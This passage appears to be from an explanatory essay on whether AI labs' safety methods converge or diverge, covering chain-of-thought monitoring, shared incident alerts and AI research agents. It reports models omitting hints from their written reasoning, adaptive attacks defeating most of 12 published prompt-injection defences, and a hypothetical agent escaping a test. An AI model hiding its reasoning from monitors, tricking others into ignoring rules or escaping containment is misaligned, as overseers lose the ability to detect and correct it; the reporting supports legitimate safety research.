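Researchers from different labs also write safety papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. It recommended monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, because signs of bad intentions may appear there. It also warned that monitoring would not catch everything and that future training methods could make it less reliable.

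If all the labs relied on reading their models' reasoning, they could all miss the same kind of problem. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gave models hints to the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

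Joint work can also expose a shared blind spot. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences meant to stop users or documents from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. For most of these defences, the reported success rate of attacks had been near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defences' developers had worked separately, but many had made the same mistake of testing against attacks that didn't adapt.

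Whether labs should share a safety method depends on how many of them have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Suppose any method has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If five labs use the same method, there is a 10% chance that all five are unsafe and a 90% chance that none is. If they use five independent methods, the chance that all five are unsafe falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is unsafe rises to 41%. Independent methods are better if the safe labs can contain the damage from an unsafe one, but if a single unsafe lab is enough for a catastrophe, a shared method is better, especially if it is the best one the labs have.

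Labs could share news of failures and still choose their own remedies. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and Meta did not, and it sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. If one lab reports how an agent escaped from a test, the others can look for the same weakness and fix it in different ways. But an alert detailed enough to be useful could also reveal how the lab trains its models, so a level-5 lab would find it very hard to send.

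### Research by AI agents

Labs increasingly use AI agents to do research, which could change how ideas spread between them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these figures don't mean that agents do half of OpenAI's research.

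If agents replace some researchers, fewer people will know a lab's secrets and be able to take them to another lab or share them socially. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another. A lab may have to choose between strictly limiting what each agent can access and letting agents draw on everything the lab knows.

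The case for divergence rests on a forecast that automated research will make the leading lab more secretive. Shlegeris expects a lab that pulls ahead in this way to hold back its best models, and he thinks gossip might stop. He also expects companies to sell more finished applications, which reveal less about the underlying model. His estimate that insiders are 2.5 months ahead would then matter more, because if research went four times as fast, 2.5 months would contain as much progress as ten months do now. Shlegeris acknowledges that regulation could instead make labs less secretive. California's SB 53, for example, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

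How far the leader's methods diverge would depend on whether its rivals speed up too. The number of important secrets a lab holds at any time is roughly

discoveries per year × years each one stays secret

If a lab makes two important discoveries a year and rivals need a year to match each one, it holds about two secrets at any time. If only its own research becomes four times as fast, it holds about eight. If its rivals also speed up and match each discovery in three months, it holds about two again.

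The case for further convergence is also a forecast. It assumes that agents at different labs will have similar ideas because they were trained on similar text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models predictably compare time to a river. If agents are as predictable when they suggest experiments, separate labs could test the same ideas without any contact. Faster research would also help labs rediscover each other's secrets.

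An early sign of this may have appeared in mathematics. Bauschard (2026) notes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of the same 47-year-old conjecture five hours apart in November. This is weak evidence, because both labs knew which famous problems to try, and one may have published early after hearing about the other's proof. It would be stronger evidence if their agents independently chose the same obscure problem.

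Convergence seems more likely while the top labs remain close, as Anthropic and OpenAI are now, because neither can risk holding back its best models for long. If one lab pulls far ahead, Shlegeris's forecast becomes more plausible. The leader's methods might then be really different from everyone else's, but the other labs' models could be too weak to check the leader's work.
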